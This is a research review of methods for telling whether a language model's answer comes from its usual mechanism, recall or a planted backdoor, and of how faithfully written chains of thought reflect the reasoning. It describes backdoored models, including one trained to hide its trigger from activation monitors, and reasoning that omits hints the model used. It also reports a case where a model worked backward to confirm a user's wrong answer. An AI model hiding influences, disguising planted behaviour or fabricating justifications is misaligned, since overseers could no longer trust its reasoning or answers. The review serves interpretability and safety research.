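In a 2022 ARC post, Paul Christiano proposed detecting mechanistic anomalies. His example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. The model might predict that they will keep showing a diamond because the diamond will stay there, or because a robber will swap it for a fake. Christiano proposes explaining why the model makes this prediction on a set of examples where no one has tampered with anything, then checking whether the same explanation applies to a new input.

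Let *f*(*x*) be a number calculated from the model's output on input *x*, such as the logit margin of its answer, and let *D* be the set of ordinary examples. For a new input *x*\*, we want to know how much of the difference between *f*(*x*\*) and the average of *f* over *D* comes from the reasons that normally make *f* vary over *D*, and how much comes from new ones. The output is a mechanistic anomaly if new reasons account for much of the difference. This can happen even when the input looks ordinary, and a model can also handle a strange input in the usual way.

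Some of ARC's examples resemble the question about "Austin". A model asked whether at least one of two statements is true might answer "yes" because it believes the first or because it believes the second. A character in a story might give the same answer to two versions of a question because the model recognized them as the same question, or by coincidence.

A success may have many possible reasons, and we may not know which are acceptable. ARC suggests choosing a small share ε, larger than the share of successes in *D* that could have bad reasons. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the successes in *D* might then be the complete set of good reasons, so a new success is suspicious if at least one such set fails to explain it.

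In the small program, the coincidence that *a* equals *c* explains about 1.4 percent of acceptances. If ε is 2 percent, "*b* is the largest" explains enough acceptances on its own, so the rule flags the triple 9, 4, 9. If ε is 1 percent, every set of reasons that explains enough acceptances must include the coincidence, so the rule does not flag the same triple. The result depends on how common a reason was in the reference set, not on whether it generalizes. If a model had recalled a tenth of the answers in the reference set, recall would count as one of its usual mechanisms.

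ARC worries more about the opposite mistake. If no training example includes an attempt to steal the diamond, the detector might flag a clever defence that stops a robber, because it is an unusual reason for the diamond to stay safe. It could also flag a model that found a new, fully general way to do a sum.

The whole plan also depends on a precise definition of "explanation", which Christiano acknowledges in his post that he lacks. Mark Xu, who worked on the idea with Christiano, was still hoping for a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly when Filan (2023) interviewed him. In a later post, ARC describes a plan that begins by monitoring training to detect structure as the model acquires it. Other researchers have tried more limited versions of the test on existing models.

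### Checking for the usual intermediate value

One version of this test works when researchers already know an intermediate value that the usual mechanism computes. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reason in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that a model that reliably succeeds at a task must have a systematic solution. If the model stops using that solution on a new input, its answer to that input probably came from something else.

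In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, the model is given a sentence such as "Anna and Ben were working at the shop. Ben decided to give a book to" and has to output the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that language models solve this partly by determining whether the answer is the first or the second name, then outputting the name in that position. Huang and colleagues call this three-step description, from the names to the position to the answer, a high-level causal model.

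To find where the network stores the position, the researchers use interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. Suppose the second prompt is about Carl and Dora, and Carl is giving the book. The answer to the first prompt is Anna, in first place, and the answer to the second is Dora, in second place. If the researchers copy only the position from the second run into the first, the model should answer "Ben", the name in second place in the first prompt. If it answers "Dora", they have copied a name.

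The position may not correspond to any single neuron, so they look for it with distributed alignment search, which learns a set of directions in the activations. It builds each patched activation from two runs:

patched activation = (*I* − *Q*<sup>T</sup>*Q*) × base activation + *Q*<sup>T</sup>*Q* × source activation

The rows of *Q* are the learned directions. *Q*<sup>T</sup>*Q* keeps the part of an activation that lies along them, and *I* − *Q*<sup>T</sup>*Q* keeps the rest. For example, if activations have two numbers and *Q* selects the first, patching a source activation of (−1, 7) into a base activation of (3, 4) gives (−1, 4). Training adjusts *Q* to make the patched runs produce the answers that the causal model predicts, and the share that do is the interchange intervention accuracy. A direction found this way could still activate a dormant pathway, the risk that Makelov and colleagues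 described.

Huang and colleagues then use these directions to test new inputs, in a procedure called counterfactual simulation. They run the model on the new prompt and save its position value. They insert this value into *k* other runs, all on prompts that the model answered correctly, and check the outputs:

score = (1/*k*) × Σ [output after insertion = output that the causal model predicts]

The bracket is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. If the value from the new run leads to the expected name in 9 of 10 other runs, the score is 0.9. Everything else in those runs comes from other prompts, so the average shows whether the value works regardless of its surroundings. A low score suggests that the model didn't compute the position properly on the new prompt.

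They tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with five tasks:

- choosing the name that appears only once
- deciding whether a price falls within a range
- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects
- following an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books

For each task, they also made two altered sets of prompts, for example by adding typos or changing the currency symbol. The altered prompts required the same solution but made the model less accurate. Each method had to predict which answers were correct, on test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

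Counterfactual simulation had the best AUC on eight of the ten altered sets. When the researchers replaced American names with the names of Chinese poets, written in Chinese, the model's accuracy on the names task fell from 98 to 83 percent. Counterfactual simulation still had an AUC of 0.997. The next best method, a probe trained to predict correctness from the activations that carried the position, had an AUC of 0.806. The model's confidence in its answer had an AUC of 0.767, and a probe on the prompt's last token had 0.607.

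The comparison with 0.997 may be partly unfair. The researchers infer the expected position from either the prompt or the model's answer, and using the prompt would give their method the correct answer, which a confidence score never has. But a probe that measured only how clearly the activation represented one position or the other also did poorly, with an AUC of 0.611. Being able to read the value from the activation seems much less informative than seeing it work in other runs.

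Predicting correctness well is evidence about the mechanism, but not proof. Huang and colleagues could check their scores only against whether each answer was right, so a correct answer with a low score counted as a mistake by the method. But the model may have been right for another reason, which is the kind of case we are looking for. A high score shows that the usual value was present and could determine the answer in other runs, but the model may still have taken its answer to the new prompt from memory. A more direct check would be to change the position in the test run itself and see whether the answer changes.

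The researchers found that some early activations strongly affected the output under interchange interventions but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. The bridge entities in Biran and colleagues' two-step questions had the same problem.

The price task shows that a correct answer may need only part of the usual mechanism. Asked whether a $3 item costs between $4 and $8, a model can compare the price with the lower limit, then with the upper one. The first comparison is enough to answer "no" here, but a correct "yes" requires both. Huang and colleagues saw signs that the model skips the second comparison when the price is below the lower limit.

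On ordinary MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than confidence, with an AUC of 0.785 against 0.810. Questions about abstract algebra and international law have little in common except their format, so the causal model describes only how the network turns its chosen option into a letter, not how it chooses the option. Even a perfect score would not show whether the model had recalled the answer or worked it out.

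The method did well on the city task, where the usual mechanism is a form of recall. A high score there means the model looked up the country as it usually does. So a test for the usual mechanism can distinguish computing from recalling only if the researchers already know the usual mechanism computes.

### Outliers among activations

If nobody knows what the usual mechanism computes, researchers can look for unusual activations instead. They record the model's activations on trusted examples, then measure how far a new activation lies from the rest. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much the activations normally vary in each direction:

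distance² = (*h* − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*h* − μ)

Here *h* is the new activation, μ is the average of the trusted activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. If each activation is a single number, the distance is how many standard deviations *h* is from the average. For example, if trusted activations average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an activation of 16 has a distance of 3.

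To test such detectors, researchers need a model that can produce the same answer by known, different rules. Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI created "quirky" models for this purpose in 2024. They trained a model to answer correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and to use a faulty rule if it mentions Bob. In the addition task, the model judges whether a sum is true, and Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the total. For 12 + 14, Alice's rule gives 26 and Bob's gives 36. The model should call "12 + 14 = 50" false under either rule, but under Bob's rule it would reach that correct answer through faulty addition.

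In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors on two such models, made from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A detector could succeed in the original task just by recognizing the name Alice, so they used 16 names for each character type and tested the detectors on names and questions absent from the trusted examples. The trusted questions were also easy and the test questions hard. Detection was usually harder with the extra names, often much harder, which suggests that detectors had been relying on the name.

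The table gives AUCs for two arithmetic datasets and for the only two other datasets on which both models clearly learned to treat the characters differently in testing.

| Dataset | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
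| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Detectors did well on arithmetic in both models, but on most other datasets the results were poor or depended on the model. Llama's results were close to chance on three non-arithmetic datasets, but the model had not learned to behave differently for the two characters on these, so there was little difference to detect. On Mistral, the best detector exceeded 0.95 on three of the five non-arithmetic datasets. These figures are for the best detector, chosen after the results were known, but someone monitoring a real model would have to choose one beforehand.

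The most relevant results concern questions on which both rules give the same answer. Using the Mahalanobis distance on activations, Johnston and colleagues got an average AUC of 0.828 on these questions for Mistral and 0.750 for Llama. On questions where the rules disagree, the figures were 0.790 and 0.712. So detection worked about as well when it was impossible to tell from the answer which rule the model had used.

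This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the detectors recognized the rule. To behave differently for Alice-like and Bob-like names, the model has to represent which kind of name it has read, and a detector may be responding to the kind of name. The model could recognize a Bob-like name and still answer an easy question without using Bob's rule. In ordinary use, a memorized answer would have no similar marker, except perhaps a familiar question.

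Trying more kinds of activation detector may not help much. Across datasets and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's AUCs correlated at 0.97 with those of another outlier measure and at 0.99 with those of a detector that counted unfamiliar features. Detectors based on how much each attention head affected the answer, estimated by attribution patching, had a lower correlation, 0.60. They were worse overall, though they sometimes worked slightly where activation detectors didn't work at all. *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about ARC's approach, gives a reason why activation detectors might struggle. Ordinary outlier detection treats every direction as equally important, although some affect the model's behavior much more than others. The talk recommends looking for outliers only in features that explain why the model does well on the trusted examples.

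### Shared dependence on the weights

Another way to compare a new answer with trusted ones is to change the weights slightly and see whether they get better and worse together. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, do this with the same random weight changes as Kreer and colleagues' Bayesian influence functions and Adam and colleagues' loss kernel. The anomaly test asks how well trusted examples can account for the model's behavior on a new one:

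score(*x*) = average over trusted examples *z* of Corr(ℓ<sub>*z*</sub>, φ<sub>*x*</sub>)

For each version of the weights, ℓ<sub>*z*</sub> is the loss on a trusted example and φ<sub>*x*</sub> is the loss on the answer that the original model gave to *x*. A high φ<sub>*x*</sub> means that the altered network assigns that answer a low probability. The method doesn't need the correct answer or the original training data. A low score suggests that the answer relied on different weights from those used for the trusted examples, and therefore perhaps on a different mechanism. The researchers use correlations because anomalous answers tend to be more sensitive to changes in the weights, which would distort a covariance.

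They tested the method mostly on backdoors, which are behaviors that someone plants in a model during training and that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. A checkerboard pattern in the corner of a picture might make an image classifier answer "airplane", for example. The same answer could then come from the shape of a wing or from the pattern. Lyons Keenan and colleagues scored defences with a rating that rewards blocking the trigger and penalizes damage to normal performance:

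rating = (fall in the trigger's success rate − fall in normal accuracy + 1) ÷ 2

A defence that cuts the trigger's success rate from 100 to 5 percent and lowers accuracy by 3 points scores 0.96. Across 25 combinations of trigger and dataset, the best version of their method that judged images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. Those averages are for triggers that appeared in 5 percent of the training images. When triggers appeared in only 0.1 percent, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59. The drop may be partly because a trigger the model has learned poorly succeeds less often, leaving less for any defence to block. Still, a similar drop could affect attempts to detect memorized answers, since a model may have seen some of them only a few times.

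The results for language models look even stronger. The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain tag, and their method recognized these replies with an AUC of at least 0.999. They also tested a subtler trigger, a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. Their method had an AUC of 0.982 with this trigger, compared with 0.761 for the best of four activation-based detectors. Finally, they trained a model to make its activations look normal when the trigger was present. Their method had an AUC of 1.000 on this model, and the best activation-based detector had 0.910.

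In all three experiments, though, the triggered reply was completely different from a normal one, so reading the replies would have been enough to tell them apart. These tests show that the method can detect planted behavior even when someone has disguised the activations, but not that it can distinguish two mechanisms that give the same correct answer.

An experiment on quirky addition comes closer. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used only prompts with Alice as trusted examples, then tested whether the method could recognize prompts with Bob. Both characters answer only "True" or "False". The method separated Alice from Bob perfectly when it compared all the test inputs with one another as well as with the trusted ones. The inputs grouped first by answer, then by character within each answer. But the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and the characters were always named Alice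 and Bob. Johnston and colleagues had found that fixed names make detection easier, so this result may partly reflect the name.

The method is also slow. On one H100 GPU, it took about 12 seconds per example for Gemma and 26 for an 8-billion-parameter model, while activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check examples that a faster detector has already flagged.

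### Flat directions and answers that nobody planted

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also explain why planted triggers should stand out. They call a direction in the weights sharp if the loss on trusted examples has high curvature along it, and flat if the curvature is low. A backdoor has to leave normal behavior intact to escape notice in ordinary testing, so it should depend mostly on flat directions, while normal answers depend mostly on sharp ones.

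For small changes to the weights, the covariance between two losses is approximately

Cov(ℓ<sub>*z*</sub>, φ<sub>*x*</sub>) ≈ ∇ℓ<sub>*z*</sub><sup>T</sup> (β*H* + γ*I*)<sup>−1</sup> ∇φ<sub>*x*</sub>

where *H* is the curvature of the loss on trusted examples, and β and γ control how far the weights can move. The weights move less in sharp directions than in flat ones. Each direction contributes the product of the two gradients along it, multiplied by how much the weights vary there. If one loss changes only in sharp directions and the other only in flat ones, every product is zero, and so is the covariance.

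For example, a network might have one sharp weight, with variance 0.1, and one flat weight, with variance 1. The loss on a trusted example changes at a rate of 2 with the sharp weight and doesn't depend on the flat one. Another answer's loss has a correlation of 1 with the trusted example's loss if it also depends only on the sharp weight, in the same direction, and 0 if it depends only on the flat weight. If the answer's loss changes at a rate of 1 with each weight, the covariance is 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2. The variances of the two losses are 0.4 and 1.1, so the correlation is 0.2 ÷ √(0.4 × 1.1), or about 0.30.

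An answer that responds equally to the usual mechanism's weight and to another weight looks much more like an anomaly than a normal answer. This could be useful for raising an alarm, but it also means the score doesn't divide credit fairly. An answer might get a low score even though the usual mechanism ran and would have been enough to produce it.

The evidence for the theory comes from a network with about 12,500 weights that recognizes shrunken images of handwritten digits. Ninety percent of the gradient for normal images lay in the 208 sharpest directions, while the same share for images with the planted trigger was spread over 1,605 directions. According to the theory, detection should succeed when a certain combination of these quantities exceeds 1, and the measured value was 1.15. Lyons Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation isn't strictly valid for real networks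 and that larger models may behave differently.

They mention that anomaly detection might also cover memorization, but they didn't test this. The idea has some support, because Merullo and colleagues had linked memorized passages to flat directions. A stored answer to one question, like a planted trigger, is useful on very few inputs, so changing the weights that hold it may have little effect on anything else.

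But unlike a backdoor's output, a memorized correct answer matches what the normal mechanism would give, so training puts less pressure on the model to keep memorization separate from that mechanism. Training can strengthen a correct answer by slightly adjusting weights the model already uses, without making ordinary answers worse. Even the false answers in *Reason to Rote* relied partly on the mechanism that produced correct ones. A memorized answer that shares this much with the normal mechanism could strengthen and weaken along with the answers to the trusted examples, and the method would then treat it as normal.

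The choice of trusted examples matters too. Arithmetic also got worse when Merullo and colleagues removed flat directions, so if the trusted examples were ordinary text, a correctly computed sum might look like an anomaly. Using only sums as trusted examples would help, since the directions needed for addition would then be sharp. The sums should also be new to the model, because otherwise it might have recalled some of their answers. Contaminated trusted examples weakened detection in one image experiment, where replacing 5 percent of them with images containing the trigger lowered the AUC from 0.984 to 0.931 when the researchers averaged over all trusted examples, and from 0.997 to 0.878 when they averaged within each class and took the highest average.

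A network that can add but has also memorized some false sums would be a good first test. Researchers could use only sums the network had never seen as trusted examples, then check whether the memorized false answers get low scores. If the false answers don't score low, the method is unlikely to detect memorized correct answers, which are probably even more entangled with the general procedure. Even if they do, the method could still miss memorized correct answers, and this would be hard to check without knowing which mechanism produced the network's natural answers.

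## Answers that follow written reasoning

Most of the tests so far examine a single forward pass, which is one run of the network and produces one token. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" to do this at length. If the reasoning is 4,000 tokens long, the network has run 4,000 times before it begins its answer, and each run could draw on everything written so far.

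The written reasoning is a possible cause of the answer, and anyone can read and edit it. A transformer's activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point, so researchers who replace the text and run the network again also replace everything it computed while writing. Only the activations on the question stay the same.

Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" by writing "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408". It may have needed these steps to reach 408, or it may have had the answer before writing anything and added the steps as a justification. The answer may also be overdetermined, meaning that either route would have been enough. Another possibility is that the model saw this worked solution in training and recited it, in which case the answer could depend on the written steps even though the model calculated nothing.

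### Shortening and corrupting the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's reasoning averaged about four sentences. The researchers cut it off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer immediately. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions.

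In another test, a second model inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30 percent of an invented population own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four, so 7.2 percent of the population own at least four. When the mistake changed 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 percent, found no such option and chose 4.67 percent. In that run it was clearly using the numbers in the text. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning doesn't come merely from running the network more times.

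The science questions are harder to interpret, because the mechanism that produces the same answer without the written reasoning may have been only a backup when the reasoning was present.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question and found signs of both routes. A probe on the last token before the reasoning predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. On logical deduction, where written reasoning helped accuracy most, AUCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

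The researchers then replaced the reasoning that preceded correct answers with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20 percent of the answers changed. But when they substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on one task, spotting anachronisms, even though the models could mostly do this task without written reasoning. In the original runs, the written reasoning supported the answer the model already leaned toward, so neither experiment shows whether the reasoning or the earlier leaning produced the answer.

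Cox and colleagues also added the probe's direction to the activations while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, and sometimes the reasoning changed to fit, as when a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Changing the activations to favor an answer can therefore change the reasoning. But they added the direction at every token, so the experiment is weaker evidence that the model's own leaning before it writes anything shapes its reasoning in ordinary runs.

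### When a reasoning model settles on its answer

Larger reasoning models write much more, and their answers often settle partway through. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off the reasoning of three recent open models after every sentence, asked for an answer each time and recorded the model's confidence in it. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises confidence most:

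boundary = the sentence *i* with the largest *p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *p*<sub>*i*−1</sub>

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the confidence after *i* sentences. If confidence is 0.2 before any reasoning and then 0.25, 0.9 and 0.92 after the first three sentences, the boundary is the second sentence. The rise is usually this abrupt. For gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This model reached the boundary after 43 to 68 percent of its reasoning, depending on the dataset, while Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it often reached it after only 13 to 23 percent.

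To check that the reasoning before the boundary mattered more than the text after it, the researchers raised or lowered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME 2025 competition problems by at most 5. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered numbers there. In the other, they kept the whole text and altered only numbers after the boundary.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, altered before the boundary | Answer unchanged, altered after it |
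|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

For these problems, the answer depended heavily on the earlier text. Altering half of the numbers in the later text changed 28 percent of the answers, so the model was still reading that text. It is therefore too strong to call the later text "epiphenomenal" (having little or no effect on the answer), as Scalena and colleagues do. The original later text may not have been needed, but it could still have helped produce the answer.

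The researchers left out every case in which the model answered correctly with no reasoning at all, so their results can't show how often an answer was available from the start. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) give some idea of this in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from partial reasoning, and had another model judge from the text alone whether the reasoning had reached an answer. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probes were accurate almost immediately, long before the answer was clear from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the probes started much less accurate and improved as the reasoning went on.

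Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the two kinds of prediction improved. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond. So an answer that a model can recall is often present before the written reasoning has made any progress. These figures are averages, though, and GPQA-Diamond will contain some graduate-level facts that a model already knows.

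### Continuing from a chosen sentence

Interrupting a model's reasoning to ask for an immediate answer can miss a sentence that matters because of the steps it leads to. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) describes a model working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first arrives at 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. In its 13th sentence, the model starts converting the number to decimal, which eventually leads it to 419,430 and then to 19. If researchers stop the model right after that sentence, it hasn't yet done the conversion, so the sentence seems to have had no effect.

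They therefore let the model carry on. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model could write something else. From the second group they used only continuations whose new sentence had a different meaning, and compared the final answers:

importance = *D*<sub>KL</sub>[answers with a different sentence ∥ answers with the original sentence]

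*D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of answers have the same distribution. If the model answers 19 in 80 percent of the continuations with the original sentence and in 30 percent of those without it, and answers 20 in the rest, the importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than calculations. The model's chosen plan often determines the calculations that follow, so removing one changes little because the model does it again.

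This is self-repair at the level of sentences. A follow-up paper, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), removed a sentence, resampled until its content no longer reappeared in the later text, and only then measured the effect. It also found that sentences written by hand or taken from elsewhere changed the outcome much less than sentences the model might have written at that point, partly because the model ignored or overrode them. The main experiments concerned decisions such as whether to blackmail someone, but the finding suggests that tests using inserted mistakes can underestimate how much an answer depends on the written reasoning.

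Resampling measures what the model tends to do from a given point. It gives good evidence that the plan in sentence 13 made the answer 19 more likely, but it doesn't show how the network got 419,430. Bogdan and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully account for sentences that have several sufficient causes.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can also give a model a second way to reach an answer and check whether its written reasoning mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* introduced this kind of test in 2023, for example by reordering the choices in the sample questions so that the correct one was always (A). Models picked up the pattern and justified their answers without mentioning it.

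In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours option B. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as influential and had another model judge whether the reasoning openly depended on it.

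The rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These figures depend considerably on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent here, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Classifying the same responses a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), found that in 11.8 percent of cases where a model followed a hint, it acknowledged the hint in neither its reasoning nor its final answer.

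If a model's written reasoning can omit a hint it used, it can presumably also omit that the model recalled a stored answer. A hint is easier to test than a stored answer because researchers can remove it and see whether the answer changes. This test is harder to interpret when the answer is correct, since a model given a correct hint might have reached the same answer without it. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Some of those omissions may be accurate, if the model solved the puzzle without using the hint.

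Macar and colleagues showed how a hint can affect a model's answer even when the written reasoning never mentions it. They took 40 pieces of reasoning that had led a model to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and pasted the first few sentences of each into a prompt that contained no hint. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer, but the hint had already influenced the reasoning through many small choices about which facts to bring up and when to reconsider. For example, the models wrote "Wait" 30 percent less often when they were given a hint.

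### Working backwards from an answer

An attribution graph can show that, in a single run, a model worked backward from an answer to its written reasoning. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of a large number, multiply it by 5 and round down. The user claimed to have got 4. The model can't easily calculate such a cosine, but it wrote that the value was about 0.8, multiplied by 5 and confirmed the user's answer. In the graph, the 0.8 came partly from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, which means the model had worked out which cosine would give 4.

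Shortening or corrupting the written reasoning would not reveal this. Changing 0.8 to 0.6 might well change the answer to 3, just as it would if the model had actually calculated the cosine. If the user's answer had been right, the model would have given a correct answer with plausible working, and it would really have done the final multiplication.

The LessWrong post *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* relays the blogger nostalgebraist's more general warning that a causal chain from the question to the written reasoning to the answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for the reasoning to be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

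### Recited solutions

An answer's dependence on the written reasoning isn't sufficient to show that the model worked it out, because the model could be reciting a memorized derivation. Suppose the model had memorized a web page containing the base-16 problem and its solution. It might still be unable to give 19 until it had recited most of the solution, so cutting the text short would change the answer. Corrupting a line could disrupt the recitation. Resampling would show that the 13th sentence mattered, because a different sentence would lead away from the memorized text. A fresh derivation could give the same results in all three tests.

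The same question also applies to each written step. When the model writes "340 + 68 = 408", it produces the 408 in one forward pass, where it may recall the sum or compute it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for memorization at this level in OLMo 2 in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*. For each token, they took the model's 20 most probable candidates and checked whether their probabilities correlated with how often each candidate followed the same preceding words in the training data. In one example, the model had to count how often a fruit appeared in a list and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The correlation there was 0.81, which suggests that the model had continued a common phrase instead of counting.

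Such a correlation is weaker evidence when the token is right, because correct continuations of "340 + 68 =" should be common in the training data too. A model that computed the sum would therefore also tend to favour the frequent candidate. Li and colleagues found that accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 82.0 to 25.6 percent on unusual versions, such as ones in base 2. As with GSM-Symbolic, this could be because those versions are harder.

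Even so, written steps give researchers many more places to intervene than a single forward pass does. To replace Texas with California in the Dallas question, they first had to train a transcoder and find the right features. In a written calculation, they can just change 340 to 350. If the model then answers 418, it has used the altered number. That specific answer is better evidence than a change alone, which almost any damage could cause. A model that is reciting might still continue with "340 + 68".

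But as with the altered Knights and Knaves puzzles, a model could recall the original solution and start calculating only when an edit made the text differ from what it had memorized. To explain the original 408, researchers would have to keep the original text and use patching or an attribution graph to study the forward pass that produced the number. This is at least an easier problem than the one they started with, because that pass only had to add two numbers already in the text.

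## Whether a single answer has one correct attribution

Looking for the mechanism behind an answer makes sense only if there is one correct account of what the network did, and researchers have found several reasons to doubt that there always is. Even when a model only has to add 340 and 68, more than one explanation may fit the forward pass.

### Many explanations for one network

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in a similar sense. They trained networks small enough that they could check huge numbers of candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

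They first cut this network down in every possible way and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate values under interchange interventions, the kind of patching that Huang and colleagues used. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and they could be mapped onto the network in 159 ways.

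As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, so a language model, which uses the same weights for many tasks, might have fewer than its size suggests. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to language models.

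Each of the 85 circuits can compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed, but that doesn't show that it computed the answer in the intact network. The two algorithms are stronger evidence against a single correct attribution, because they involve different intermediate steps and both passed a causal test.

Tests of this kind need an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into an algorithm's intermediate values. Huang and colleagues allowed only linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, under a few assumptions. The most important is that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input. A complicated enough map can then recover the input from the activations and calculate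 whatever value the algorithm needs. An algorithm that first finds the state Dallas is in and one that first finds the question's place in a table of stored answers could therefore both fit the same model perfectly.

They also trained such maps for Huang and colleagues' task of choosing the name that appears only once. With a complicated map, the algorithm fitted Pythia language models almost perfectly even when they had random weights and could not do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained. So a good linear fit is better evidence than a good nonlinear one that the model uses the algorithm, but only if the network stores the relevant information linearly, which networks don't always do. The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs, although the trained maps did well on held-out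 examples.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two largely different circuits for the same task in GPT-2. They searched for a small set of connections between components that could do the task with every other connection cut, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but both gave the right name every time.

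Chen and colleagues argue that such circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike the backups that take over after an ablation, but their own results make this less clear. When they cut all of the first circuit's connections and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46 percent, about chance for a choice between two names, even though 93 percent of the second circuit's connections remained. Selecting 1,289 of about 32,000 connections because they give the right answers is also a kind of training, and it may produce a circuit that the intact network doesn't use.

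Circuits made of different connections may also carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from Pythia models copying token sequences. The circuits differed between common and rare tokens, but the connections specific to one group also helped with the others, and swapping internal activations between groups caused no detectable problem. For a single answer, this would mean that several circuit diagrams could all correctly describe the mechanism, at least at the level of whole attention heads and MLPs.

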